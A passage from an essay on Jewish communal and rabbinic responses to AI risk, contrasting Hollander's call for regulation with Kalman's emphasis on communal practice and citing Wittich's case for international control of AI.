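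A likelier obstacle is that no one in the Jewish world is responsible for the issue. Sara Wolkenfeld of Sefaria told Jewish Insider that it is "not clear whose job it is to think about this", and Krieger said that most Jewish leaders know little about AI. No rabbinic text has had nearly the reach of the pope's encyclical. Existing organisations would have to take on the work, which may be why Hollander addressed their funders.

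Kalman made an earlier version of this complaint in March 2024. He suspected that good questions are sometimes more satisfying than hard answers, and warned that Jews who only ask questions will lose their credibility as a moral force. He was worried about the standing of Jewish ethics, whereas Hollander is worried about everyone's safety. In Richardson's paper, Kalman expects the distinctive Jewish contribution to AI policy to come from communal practice, such as local communities' limits on technology on the Sabbath, while Hollander emphasizes regulation. Communal limits, like the Haredi bans, apply only to a community's own members, so regulation is the better response to the danger of losing control of AI.

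Hollander may find unexpected allies. Byron argues that Haredi rabbis and the secular left both see AI as a threat to the whole social fabric. So far the rabbis have asked their followers to fast, pray and give up AI rather than lobby for laws, but Haredi leaders in New York have long lobbied on other matters.

No published reply to Hollander has turned up in the three weeks since his article. Wittich (2026), a German Jewish writer, had reached a similar conclusion before him in *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an opinion piece for the weekly Jüdische Allgemeine. Writing on 27 September, nearly three weeks after Coxon's resignation, she asked whether the industry's warnings were honest or self-serving. She argued that if AI really threatens to become so dangerous, it should be put under international control, not left to voluntary restraint. Her conclusion doesn't require much trust in the companies,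 because if they are sincere, they have described a danger too great to leave to their goodwill, and if they are exaggerating for profit, they are poor judges of how far to restrain themselves.
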